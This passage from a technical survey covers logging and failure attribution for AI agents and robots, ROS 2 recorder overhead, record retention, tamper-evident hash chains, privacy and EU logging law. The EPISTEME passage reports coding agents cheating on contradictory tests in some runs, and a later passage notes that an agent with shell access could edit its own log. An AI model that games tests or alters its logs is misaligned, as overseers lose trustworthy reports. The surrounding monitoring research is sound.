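| Who&When, 184 runs | Dependency graph | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Whole log at once | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Dependency graph | 85.4% | 80.3% |

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When made by replaying runs up to a chosen point and injecting one error. The simplest method finds the exact step four times as often on these runs as on the original Who&When runs. One likely reason is that injected errors stand out more than natural ones, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to accuracy on real failures. Even the better method picks the wrong step in nearly half of the original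 runs.

**Extra information that helped.** Zhao and colleagues point out that a low score can mean that the method is weak or that the record lacks the evidence. A researcher can separate the two by keeping the method fixed and varying the record. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 220 failed runs from three agent systems. The records include each agent's full input as well as its output, and run details such as the task instruction, each agent's configuration and the system's design. The table gives the results for a method in which an agent looks up parts of the record as it needs them.

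| Record available | Responsible agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without details of the run | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Removing the inputs hurt diagnosis more than removing the details of the run did, especially for finding the exact step. This makes sense, because an agent that repeats a false statement from its input has made a different mistake from one that invents it, even though their outputs may be identical. Chen and colleagues also judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers couldn't reliably identify the cause from outputs alone. These findings matter to anyone designing a record, because many logs omit inputs to save space.

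More data can also overwhelm the reader. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had experts mark every error they could find in 148 OpenTelemetry traces, 841 in total. The best model then available, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the type and location right for 18% of errors on research tasks and 5% on coding tasks. The coding traces averaged over 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models tested couldn't fit the full traces into their context. Newer models may well do better, but accuracy fell as traces grew longer even among the tested models that could fit them. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and warn that a more detailed log doesn't necessarily supply enough evidence.

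To handle long runs, Barke and colleagues add a list of broken rules to the record. A language model derives the rules from tool definitions, written policies and earlier steps. Each rule states when it applies and includes a test that either code or a language model carries out. The list includes the evidence for every violation. On 39 failed τ-bench runs, the list raised exact-step accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7%, a gain of about five runs. On a set of incident-response runs with a median of only three steps, the gain was within the noise.

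The list of violations can also mislead. In one run, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on that. The list drew attention to a blocked action near the end, and the judge blamed that action instead of the wrong assumption. Violations are inferred, so they can't replace the original data.

**Disagreement about the cause.** Studies define the responsible step differently, so their accuracy figures aren't directly comparable. Suppose the planner orders too light a grip, the cup falls, and a final check that should detect the empty rack doesn't. Zhang and colleagues would blame the light grip because it is the earliest decisive mistake. Chen and colleagues would blame the check, because the run was recoverable until a component responsible for catching errors failed to do so. An engineer would want to fix both. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent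 Systems* (2026) accepts several valid perspectives on one failure, and asks models to give a reason and a better action for each step they identify. A record should also allow several causes per episode and name the person or method that proposed each one.

**Testing the cause by rerunning.** Whether a mistake was decisive depends on what would have happened without it, but most labels come from reading transcripts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that accompanies failures. They want investigators to restore the system to a point mid-run, change only the suspected cause in the agent's history, and let the run continue. Chen and colleagues' version reruns the system from candidate steps, which raised accuracy at identifying the exact step of the mistake from 30.3% to 33.3%.

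A restored run can diverge from the original if the snapshot leaves out part of the state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested snapshots from 24 points in a benchmark where tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched each other, but they diverged from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when the failure rate was 20%. The snapshots lacked the position in the stream of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, every copy matched the original.

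None of these divergences changed the final grade, so comparing outcomes would have missed them. An investigator should therefore check each restored copy against an unedited continuation of the original run, not only against other copies. The edited history must also match the surroundings. If the investigator deletes the slip from the planner's history but leaves the cup on the floor, the rerun tests a situation that never occurred.

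### Robot failures and human takeovers

The software studies rely on text, but a robot's text rarely contains the cause of a slip. An investigator has to compare possible causes with the sensor data from just before the onset:

- If the grip was too light, the commanded force was low from the start and the cup slid slowly.
- If the arm hit something, joint forces jumped before the fingers moved.
- If the cup was wet, the grip force was normal, and earlier images may show water.
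- If a finger sensor failed, the log shows a slip, but the camera still shows the cup in the gripper.

A language model can turn this evidence into a readable explanation, but it should cite the readings behind each claim. Rules like those of Barke and colleagues could help find when the error occurred, although they tested only software agents. For a cup 80 mm wide, one rule might require the gripper's fingers to stay at least 75 mm apart while carrying it. The rule would flag a violation almost as soon as the cup left the gripper, long before the camera check at 14.5 seconds.

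Human takeovers can also supply error labels, but each one marks when an operator judged that something was wrong, which is closer to when the error was detected than to when it began. A nervous operator may step in when the robot was about to recover. An operator who supervises several robots may miss errors, and anyone watching from a distance will miss the silent ones. Labels from takeovers therefore overrepresent errors that are slow, visible and alarming. Storing the operator's identity and reason for each takeover lets an analyst check how much the labels depend on the operator.

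Takeovers also cut episodes short. Suppose the robot makes 20 errors and repairs 12, while an operator takes over during 6 of the other 8. Leaving out the takeovers gives a repair rate of 12 out of 14, or 86%. Counting them all as failures gives 60%, and assuming the robot would have repaired them all gives 90%. The record can't show which is closest, because nobody knows what the robot would have done. Storing "human takeover" as a separate ending and reporting the range from 60% to 90% is safer. An operator can narrow that range by letting the robot continue when a failure would do no harm.

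## Recording without disturbing the system

Recording can cause errors because a recorder uses the same network, processors and disks as the system it records. If a recorder fills the kitchen robot's network and the camera images arrive late, the policy may close the gripper where the cup was a moment earlier. The record would accurately show a fault that the recorder caused. Engineers call this kind of interference the probe effect (unrelated to the probes that read activations).

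### Why a ROS 2 recorder adds traffic

Many robots use Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), open-source software that passes messages between programs called nodes. A camera node publishes its images on a named channel called a topic, and other nodes subscribe to the topic to receive them. ROS 2 usually sends these messages through a standard called the Data Distribution Service (DDS), which delivers data only to subscribers that have announced themselves to the publisher. An ordinary recorder therefore has to subscribe like any other node, and the publisher sends it a separate copy of every message.

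Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *ros2probe*, derive the cost. If a topic carries messages of size *s* at a rate of *f* per second to *n* subscribers, the publisher sends

B(n) = n · s · f

and one recorder adds

ΔB = (n + 1) · s · f − n · s · f = s · f

If a topic carries a 1 MB message 30 times a second, each recorder adds 30 MB (240 megabits) of network traffic a second, however many subscribers the topic already has. Acknowledgements and resent messages add more if the topic is set to resend lost messages.

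The kitchen robot's three cameras each produce about 221 megabits of uncompressed images a second, or about 664 in total. The gigabit cable to the policy's computer carries about 940 megabits a second in practice, which is enough for the images. Adding a recorder on the policy's computer sends a second copy over the cable, raising the traffic to 1,327 megabits a second, more than the cable can carry. Running the recorder on the computer that the cameras plug into would keep the second copy off the cable, but it would still use processor time and memory there.

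### Measuring the disturbance

Yu and colleagues identify four forms of disturbance:

- The recorder adds to the discovery traffic that nodes exchange to find each other.
- It uses processor time and memory to unpack every message.
- It loses different messages from the ones the robot loses, so it misreports what the robot received.
- On a busy network, its copy displaces messages meant for the robot.

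The researchers who built ros2probe, a recorder that copies network packets without subscribing, compared it with the standard ROS 2 tools. The processor tests covered a laptop, a Jetson Orin NX (a small computer often used in robots) and a Raspberry Pi 4B. Seven workloads ran between two laptops, ranging from a motion sensor at 0.7 megabits a second to a mix of nine topics, modelled on autonomous driving, at about 830 megabits a second. ros2probe works with two implementations of DDS, but all the measurements used FastDDS.

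The discovery test counted messages with and without the background process that supports ROS 2's command-line tools. With one participant in the network, that process raised the count from 52 to 134, a factor of 2.6. With five, it raised the count from 1,484 to 2,247, a factor of 1.5. With ros2probe, the count stayed within about 0.5% of the count without any observer.

On the Raspberry Pi, the standard tool for measuring a topic's message rate used 26% of the processor's capacity at 500 messages a second, compared with 3.7% for ros2probe. It also occupied about 46 MB of memory, while ros2probe needed less than 4 MB.

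The most serious effect was on the real subscriber, the node that needs the data to function. The table shows the share of messages sent to it that never arrived.

| Workload and connection | No recorder | Standard tool measuring one topic's rate | Standard recorder, all topics | ros2probe, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine topics, cable, no resending | 0% | 38.5% | 75.5% | 0% |
| Nine topics, cable, resending | 24.0% | 42.5% | 79.3% | 19.5% |
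| Depth camera, wireless, resending | 1.8% | 41.8% | 41.8% | 3.1% |
| Depth camera, cable, resending | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Measuring how often just one topic published caused the 38.5% loss. That topic carried 435 megabits a second, so the extra copy sent for the measurement raised total traffic to about 1,265 megabits a second on a cable that carries 940. The loss exceeds the overload, likely in part because each 2.7 MB message travels as nearly 2,000 packets, and losing one packet can ruin the whole message. Recording every topic duplicated the entire workload and caused three-quarters of the messages to be lost.

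In the last row, the standard tools doubled the traffic, but nothing was lost because the cable had spare capacity. Engineers can therefore use the standard tools safely on a lightly loaded robot, provided they check traffic at the busiest moments and on the wireless connection as well as the average. The small differences between ros2probe and no recorder are ordinary variation between runs.

A recorder can lose different messages from the robot it is recording. In another test, the researchers deliberately dropped 10% of packets. The real subscriber lost 9.2% of its messages and the standard recorder lost 11.1%, so their overall loss rates were similar. But only 9% of the messages the subscriber lost were also missing from the recording, because the two received separate copies and the network dropped packets from each copy independently.

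For example, if the policy and the recorder each lose 100 of 1,000 images at random, only about 10 images will be missing from both. The record will contain about 90 images that the policy never received. An investigator who finds a clear image of the cup among them may conclude that the policy ignored it. ros2probe copies the packets on their way to the subscriber and identified every lost message in this test.

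### How passive capture works and where it fails

ros2probe runs on the computer that receives the messages and asks Linux for copies of the packets passing through its network connections. It never subscribes, so the publisher sends nothing extra. It learns which nodes and topics exist by reading their discovery messages. A small filter inside the operating system's kernel then copies only the packets that belong to the topics a user has requested. Gaps in the packets' sequence numbers show which messages went missing. The recordings use a standard ROS 2 format, so existing replay software can read them.

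The method has several blind spots:

- **Shared memory.** Nodes on the same computer can exchange data through shared memory, and that data never reaches a network connection. The record will show that the topic exists but contain none of its messages.
- **Other transports.** ROS 2 can also run on Zenoh, an alternative to DDS with its own message format, which ros2probe can't read.
- **Encryption.** The tool relies on reading DDS packets as plain text, so encryption would hide the contents of messages and possibly the names of topics.
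- **Unused topics.** A publisher sends nothing until a topic has a subscriber. A spare camera that no node uses would go unrecorded, whereas an ordinary recorder would become its first subscriber and start the flow of images.

A captured packet doesn't prove that the policy used the image inside it, so the record still needs image identifiers stored with each prediction.

Where passive capture fails, engineers can record from inside the software. *ros2_tracing* (2022) describes a tool that adds recording points along the path a message takes through ROS 2's code. The paper measures the tool's overhead by comparing the time from publication to handling with no recording points active and with all of them active. It excludes the first ten seconds of each run, when start-up work distorts the timing. The same comparison works for any recorder, and a team should run it on its own robot under the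 robot's heaviest normal load.

### Slow storage

Passive capture doesn't help when the disk is too slow to store the data. When Yu and colleagues recorded a topic of 33 MB a second on the Raspberry Pi, its memory card couldn't keep up, and unwritten messages accumulated in RAM. At twice that rate, they couldn't run the recording at all.

An average rate can hide this problem. The kitchen robot's combined scheme of joint data, compressed video and uncompressed images around triggers averages about 20 GB an hour, or 5.6 MB a second. But each trigger saves a minute of uncompressed images, about 5 GB at once. A card that writes 25 MB a second needs 200 seconds to store them. If one slip leads to another in that time, the memory may be full and the recorder would lose the images of the second slip.

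Compression reduces the amount to write but takes processor time. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small satellite that trained a neural network on board and used it to point itself at the Moon. ROS 2 recorded the experiments. In tests on the ground, compressing a 5 GB recording to about 4 GB took around ten minutes after the command to stop recording. Until that finished, the recording was incomplete, and its database could be left in a state that made the data hard to recover.

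That was a poor trade for a 20% saving, especially since the satellite's experimental computer typically ran for less than an hour at a time. The team instead recorded uncompressed files and compressed them later, while preparing to send them to Earth. Passive capture would not have helped either, because the satellite's nodes communicated through shared memory.

### What recording costs for a software agent

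A software agent produces far less data than a robot, and recording it adds little delay. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) reports that OpenTelemetry tracing added 0.1% to the time an agent took to complete a request. Traces averaged 4.6 MB per request, and the largest was about 27 MB. AgentSight's system-level monitor added more delay, about 2.9%.

Small delays can grow, however, when several agents wait for each other. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) added a one-second delay to a single model call. In a simple two-agent system, the whole run took about one second longer. In ChatDev, where agents with different roles design, write and test software together, it took 48 seconds longer on average, with a median of about 14 seconds.

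Those delays were deliberate and much longer than a typical logging step, so the result doesn't show that tracing slows ChatDev by this much. Part of the difference may also be ordinary variation, because the agents can take a different path on each run. But the result is a good reason to time the complete run instead of adding up the overhead of each call.

Analysing the traces costs much more than collecting them. *Insights Generator* (2026) compares five systems that use language models to find patterns across many traces. One analysis cost $5 to $44 on average, depending on the system, and took 15 to 48 minutes. The most expensive system cost about $17 on one set of traces and $71 on another with longer traces. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) recommends running simple checks on every trace and sending only the ambiguous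 ones to a language model.

Ordinary tracing uses no extra tokens because the harness copies text that already exists, but requiring the agent to explain each action does. An agent that writes 30 tokens of explanation for each of 500 tool calls produces 15,000 extra tokens, which cost about $0.38 at the $25 per million that *Insights Generator* lists for Claude Opus 4.6. If the explanations stay in the conversation, the model also has to read all the earlier ones at every later call. That adds about 3.7 million input tokens, or $19 at $5 per million. Providers usually charge less for cached text, so the actual cost would be lower, but rereading could still cost more than writing.

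### Asking an agent to report on itself

It may be worth requiring an agent to explain its actions, because a tool call alone doesn't show why the agent made it. In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) built a harness that blocks a shell command unless the model declares one of seven types, such as "collect-info" or "change-state", and gives a reason. The harness then checks the declared type against the files that changed. They tested two open-weight models on coding tasks with contradictory tests, which an agent could pass only by cheating.

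The models cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs and disclosed it in their stated reasons in 44 of them. The automatic comparison with file changes caught a false declaration in only three runs, all among those 44. The human raters judged only runs that a mechanical check had already classed as cheating, so the results don't show how many honest runs a reviewer would wrongly flag.

The experiment also had no comparison runs without declarations, so it is unclear whether having to give a reason made the models cheat less often. Several other experiments suggest that asking for written reasoning changes what models do.

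The closest evidence comes from an experiment that added a "think" field to the arguments of each tool. *Think-Augmented Function Calling* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that average success rates rose on all seven models, by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points. The software deletes the field before the tool runs, so the field can affect the outcome only by changing what else the model writes. The researchers had tuned the field's description to improve performance, so a field added only for recording might have a smaller effect.

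Longer written reasoning can reduce accuracy. *Brief Is Better* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 tasks that required choosing and calling a function. Accuracy was 44% with no written reasoning, 64% with up to 32 tokens and 25% with up to 256. Reasoning can also affect whether an agent acts. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), switching on reasoning in a 4-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy from 36% to 59% on requests that needed no tool, mostly without affecting requests that did need one.

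The same seems to apply to robots. *Action Intent as a Bridge* (2026) describes a policy that predicts its intended movement in words before it acts. In simulated tasks, this step led to more accurate actions than acting directly. The designers trained the policy to work this way, so the result doesn't show how adding a question would affect an existing policy.

Many of these changes are improvements, but they mean an agent tested with declarations may behave differently once declarations are switched off. The safest approach is to use the same setting in testing and in normal use.

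An alternative is to copy the conversation, ask the question in the copy and then discard it, so that neither the question nor the answer reaches the working agent. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) used this method to have eight models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, rate states such as focus and interest from 0 to 9. The study also used probes to read the same states from the models' activations.

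The rating question shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from their values after an ordinary user message. A neutral question about the length of the last reply shifted them by the same amount. The ratings were weakly related to the readings from before the question and more strongly related to those from after it. The copy therefore protects the original run, but the answer may describe a state that the question produced. The study covered emotional states in fairly small models, and stated goals or plans may be more reliable.

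A team can measure the effect on its own agent by running the same tasks with and without the question. If the agent normally succeeds half the time, about 100 runs in each group would usually reveal a change of 20 percentage points. Detecting a change of two points, similar to the one Wei and colleagues found, would take about 10,000 runs in each group, so most teams will be able to rule out only large effects.

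### Choosing what to leave out

If recording disturbs the system or produces too much data, designers can try the options below in order, stopping when the measured disturbance is small enough. The options can be combined, but each later one discards more evidence.

| Option | What it reduces | Rare events it loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Passive capture | Extra copies on the network | Anything in shared memory, in encrypted traffic or on an unused topic |
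| 2. Selected topics | Traffic and storage for all other topics | Faults in a signal that nobody selected, such as an overheating wheel motor |
| 3. Lower rates | Traffic and storage for each topic | Events shorter than the gap between readings, such as a brief slip |
| 4. Rolling buffer saved after a trigger | Permanent storage | Events that set off no trigger, and causes older than the buffer |
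| 5. Sampling whole runs | All recording costs for the skipped runs | Most one-off failures |

With an ordinary recorder, the amount of data in the selected topics matters more than the number of topics. Dropping a hundred small topics while keeping one large image stream may barely reduce the traffic.

Lowering the recording rate reduces network traffic only if the unwanted images are dropped before they are sent. A recorder that subscribes to all 30 images a second and discards 27 still receives the full 221 megabits a second. A small program on the camera's own computer can instead publish every tenth image on a separate topic, which reduces the recorder's traffic to 22 megabits a second.

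**Rolling buffers.** A buffer must hold enough data to cover the delay between the start of a problem and the trigger. Thirty seconds is plenty for a slip that the robot detects after 2.5 seconds, but not for the unexplained wiping if a resident reports it an hour later. Only the continuous compressed video and joint data would cover that case, and a day of both takes about 120 GB on disk. A buffer held only in memory also disappears if the power fails, so evidence of a robot crash can be lost.

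**Sampling.** Suppose one errand in 1,000 ends in a serious failure, and the recorder keeps a random 5% of errands. Over 10,000 errands there will be about 10 such failures, and the chance of recording none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Keeping every run that reports an error helps, but it misses errors the system doesn't report. Sampling suits questions about common behaviour, such as how often the robot needs a second grasp. If a team has to sample, it should keep the instruction, the final report and one closing image from every errand, so that it can at least match a later complaint to a run.

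## Storage, privacy and legal duties to keep records

Even an accurate record can be useless a year later if someone has deleted the wrong part or altered an entry. The designer has to decide how long to keep each signal, how to make alterations detectable, and who may view footage recorded inside people's homes. European law answers only a few of these questions.

### How long to keep each signal

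A single retention period for the whole record works badly because the largest signals rarely stay useful the longest. Raw video takes up a lot of storage and shows anyone who walked past, yet hardly anyone needs it after a few uneventful weeks. A policy's version number can explain a fault years later, and storing it takes only a few bytes and reveals nothing about bystanders. The table gives a possible schedule for a kitchen robot that works two hours a day, using the recording rates worked out earlier. The periods are examples, not legal minimums.

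| Signal | Volume a day | Kept for | Space needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed images around triggers | 30 GB | 7 days | 210 GB |
| Compressed video | 8.8 GB | 30 days | 264 GB |
| Joint data and commands | 1.2 GB | 180 days | 216 GB |
| Actions, goals, plans, memory changes | 0.02 GB | 1 year | 7 GB |
| Versions, calibration, permissions | Almost nothing | 5 years after replacement | Almost nothing |

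This schedule needs about 0.7 TB. Keeping everything for a year would take 14.6 TB, nearly all of it images.

How long to keep video depends on how late complaints arrive. If residents usually report damage within three weeks, a week is too short and a month is enough. A complaint should also stop the deletion of everything linked to the run it concerns, including the memory notes used in that run and the records of the earlier runs that produced them.

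Keeping some kinds of data longer than others breaks links inside the record. The second version of the robot's plan cites a camera image of the empty shelf, but that image is deleted after a month. A reader then can't tell whether it expired, was lost or was removed by someone who didn't want it seen. The recorder should therefore log each deletion with the rule behind it, and it can save a single still of any image that a plan cites. Similarly, a model's version number is of little use for a rerun unless someone also keeps the model file, which may take several gigabytes.

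### Protecting the record against alteration

A manufacturer facing a claim may control the disk that holds the evidence, and an agent that can run shell commands may be able to edit its own log. Append-only storage makes tampering harder in both cases. The recorder can add entries, but nobody can change or delete an entry through the ordinary interface until its retention period ends. An administrator with full control of the machine can often still get around this restriction.

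Chained checksums make such a change detectable. The recorder computes a hash of each entry together with the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is the new entry, h_(i−1) is the previous hash, and H is a function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. As a toy example, far too weak for real use, suppose H multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the entry and keeps the remainder after division by 97. Starting from 0, grip forces of 12, 40 and 7 newtons give hashes of 12, 63 and 55. If someone changes the first force to 13, the correct hashes become 13, 73 and 58, so none of the stored hashes match.

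A person who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute every hash after the change. To make such changes detectable, the recorder can regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the customer or an insurer. If it does this every hour, changing an entry more than an hour old produces a chain that conflicts with the outsider's copy. Cutting off the last entries leaves a chain that looks complete on its own, but the outsider's copies expose this too.

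Video can be deleted after a month without breaking the chain if the chain holds only the hash of each video file and the video is stored elsewhere. The chain still verifies after the video is gone because no entry is missing.

A valid hash chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. The chain would preserve the misleading "object held" result that the grasp returned just before the cup fell. A knocked camera or a tampered harness can also feed false data into a valid chain, and an event that was never recorded doesn't break any hash. Investigators still need a second source, and a regular "recorder running" entry so that gaps show when the recorder was off.

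### What the record reveals about people

The kitchen robot's cameras film guests, children and the letters on the counter. The robot's map is a floor plan of the home, and even its joint data shows when someone was awake and asking for errands. A software agent's tool calls can contain passwords and private messages, which is one reason to be careful before switching on OpenTelemetry's optional capture of message content.

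Storing every prompt in full also duplicates secrets. If an agent reads a password in the result of the tenth of 500 calls, and the harness resends the whole conversation with every call, the recorder saves the password another 490 times. Removing the password from the original tool result doesn't delete those copies. Storing each message once, with pointers from the prompts, leaves only one copy to protect.

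The table compares four ways to limit the exposure.

| Method | Example | Remaining risk | Cost to an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction before storage | Blur faces, remove passwords | Whatever the detector misses | The original is gone, including the hand that bumped the arm |
| Hashing | Replace an email address with its hash | Someone guesses the value | Equal values still match, but a typing error looks like a different address |
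| Separate encrypted store | Lock away video and messages, with pointers from the trace | Anyone with the key can read everything | Delay for approval, and total loss if the key disappears |
| On-device processing | Store "one person, 1.4 m away" and delete the image | The stored facts themselves | No way to check the detector or ask a new question |

Redaction is less reliable on video than its accuracy on single images suggests. A guest in view for ten seconds appears in 300 images. If a detector finds 99% of faces and its misses are independent, the chance that it leaves the guest's face visible in at least one image is about 95%. In practice misses cluster, so some guests would be redacted in every image and others would be visible in many.

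Plain hashing protects short values poorly. A four-digit door code has only 10,000 possible values, and a laptop can hash them all and find the match in well under a second. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

For most teams a separate encrypted store is the best default, because it is the only one of the four methods that preserves all the evidence. Destroying the key also deletes the data in every backup at once. The exception is passwords, which the recorder should replace with an account identifier before storing anything. An investigator may need to know which account an agent used but almost never needs the password.

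Designers can also leave out identifying fields. The UN rule on crash recorders for cars and vans, published on EUR-Lex, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. Someone who has only the recorder's data can study the braking but can't show when or where the crash happened or which vehicle was involved, so whoever removed the data from the wreck has to supply those details.

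### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI put to a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants. The second is AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is such a product itself. A coding agent usually belongs to neither group.

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation. The article lists exact fields only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

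Two further articles set the retention period. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers (the companies that put a system on the market) to keep the logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers (the organisations that use the system). Both periods must suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short, and other laws, especially on data protection, can override them. A resident who uses a robot at home has no such duty, because the definition of a deployer in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* excludes personal, non-professional use.

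Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. An employer that uses a hosted hiring agent might hold the final scores while the vendor holds the prompts and tool calls. If each deletes its records on its own schedule, nobody may be able to reconstruct a run. The parties should agree in advance on shared identifiers and retention periods.

This summer, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It left the logging duties in place. It also confirmed an exemption for older systems. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date, later units of the same model are exempt from the new duties until the design changes significantly, although systems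 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If an agent's provider replaces its language model every few months, a dated list of versions will be important evidence of whether the design has changed.

### Robots and the Machinery Regulation

The rules for robots differ because the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's Annex I where Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect Articles 12 and 19 but need not reflect Article 26. The duty to keep logs may therefore fall on the robot's manufacturer and not on the restaurant that uses it. Eurogip, a French workplace safety body, cautions that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

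In the meantime, machinery has record-keeping duties of its own. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. It requires manufacturers to build machines that do the following:

- identify the software they need for safe operation, and provide that information at any time
- collect evidence of any intervention in the software or its configuration, whether legitimate or not, and in hardware that gives access to safety-critical software
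- keep a log of interventions and of safety software versions for five years after each upload
- if their behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving", record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for one year

"Intervention" here seems to mean changing the machine's software or hardware, so the log may not include an operator who takes over the arm for fifteen seconds. The duty to record decisions covers only software that performs a safety function, such as stopping the arm when a child comes close, so it would not cover the unexplained wiping. Whether a policy counts as self-evolving is also debatable if its weights never change after training. The case is stronger for a robot that learns from its own errands. The regulation limits the use of the version log and the decision data to proving conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request, so a manufacturer needs a separate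 justification to train new models on such data.

The regulation may not cover the kitchen robot. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. It is an open question whether a mobile robot with arms is a "household appliance", but if it is, its maker would have none of the machinery duties listed above. The exclusion would not apply to the same robot built for a restaurant.

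### Automated vehicles

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules require each vehicle to carry a data storage system for automated driving that records safety-relevant data and makes it available for oversight (UN News, 2026). The rules, numbered 185, cover cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

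According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal during the drafting made camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. Later amendments changed the data recording specifications again, so manufacturers should take the figures from the adopted text. That window would cover a late braking decision, but it would not show why the car had chosen the street two minutes earlier.

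Car industry suppliers want the duty kept narrow. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns that mandatory storage of non-essential data would raise cloud costs and complicate vehicle design. Suppliers would pay some of those costs, so they have a financial interest, but the people the cameras film have their own reasons to want less data kept.

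### Limits on keeping too much

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. It exempts purely personal or household activity. This exemption may cover a resident who reviews the robot's video, but it doesn't cover a manufacturer that uploads the video to its own servers.

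The German blog datenschutz notizen treats the AI Act's six-month period as a legal baseline for retention schedules. The period applies only to the logs that the Act requires, so it doesn't justify keeping kitchen video for six months. A provider could keep event entries for six months and delete the video after 30 days, as long as the entries still serve the purposes in Article 12. Writing down a reason for each signal's retention period is tedious, but it is the best defence if a regulator later asks why the data exists.

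### Signals the laws name

| Rule | Who must act | Signals | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Provider of a high-risk system | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | The system's automatic logs | At least six months |
| Machinery Regulation, all machinery | Manufacturer | Interventions, safety software versions | Five years after upload |
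| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving machinery | Manufacturer | Data on safety-related decisions | One year after collection |
| UN rules on automated driving | Vehicle manufacturer | Safety-relevant data | Set in the technical specifications |
| GDPR | Organisation responsible for the personal data | None required | No longer than the purpose needs |

The record-keeping rules in the two EU regulations don't mention goals, plans, memory or activations. The closest is the Machinery Regulation's rule on recording safety-related decisions. That regulation also calls for some self-evolving machines to communicate planned actions to their operators, including "what it is going to do and why", but it doesn't require anyone to store the message.

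Article 12 can still cover these signals indirectly, because it defines events by their purpose. If a hiring agent could harm applicants by drifting from its instructions, a log without those instructions would do little to identify the risk. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further, arguing that the usual log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors is not enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation, weak oversight or poor repair. This is an interpretation of the law that the text of Article 12 does not settle. A more conventional engineering guide, the appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, recommends recording each inference, the versions of the data and an identifier for each run that produces a model.

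### Standards for AI logging

Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 12 into specific requirements, but they are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The main international effort is ISO/IEC 24970. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as setting out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system.

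In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that this standard had reached its final draft and that a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on a draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page already gives the international standard a 2026 number, but iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* entry lists the European version as unpublished, with a publication date of 14 June 2027. That date would leave providers less than six months before the first high-risk rules apply.

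The delay affects robot makers too. Until dedicated machinery standards exist, the Omnibus lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. Authorities will presume that a machine that follows those standards meets the corresponding requirements for high-risk AI. A logging standard could therefore shape what robots record, even though the AI Act's logging articles don't apply to them directly.

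## Testing whether the record can answer questions

A record can meet every legal duty and follow a published standard but still leave an investigator unable to explain why a robot dropped a cup. A team can test the record before an accident happens. They can check it for gaps, plant known faults and see whether anyone finds them, ask someone who did not see a run to reconstruct it, and replay the run and compare the results. Each test takes more work than the one before it but catches problems that the earlier ones miss.

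### What logging designs tend to omit

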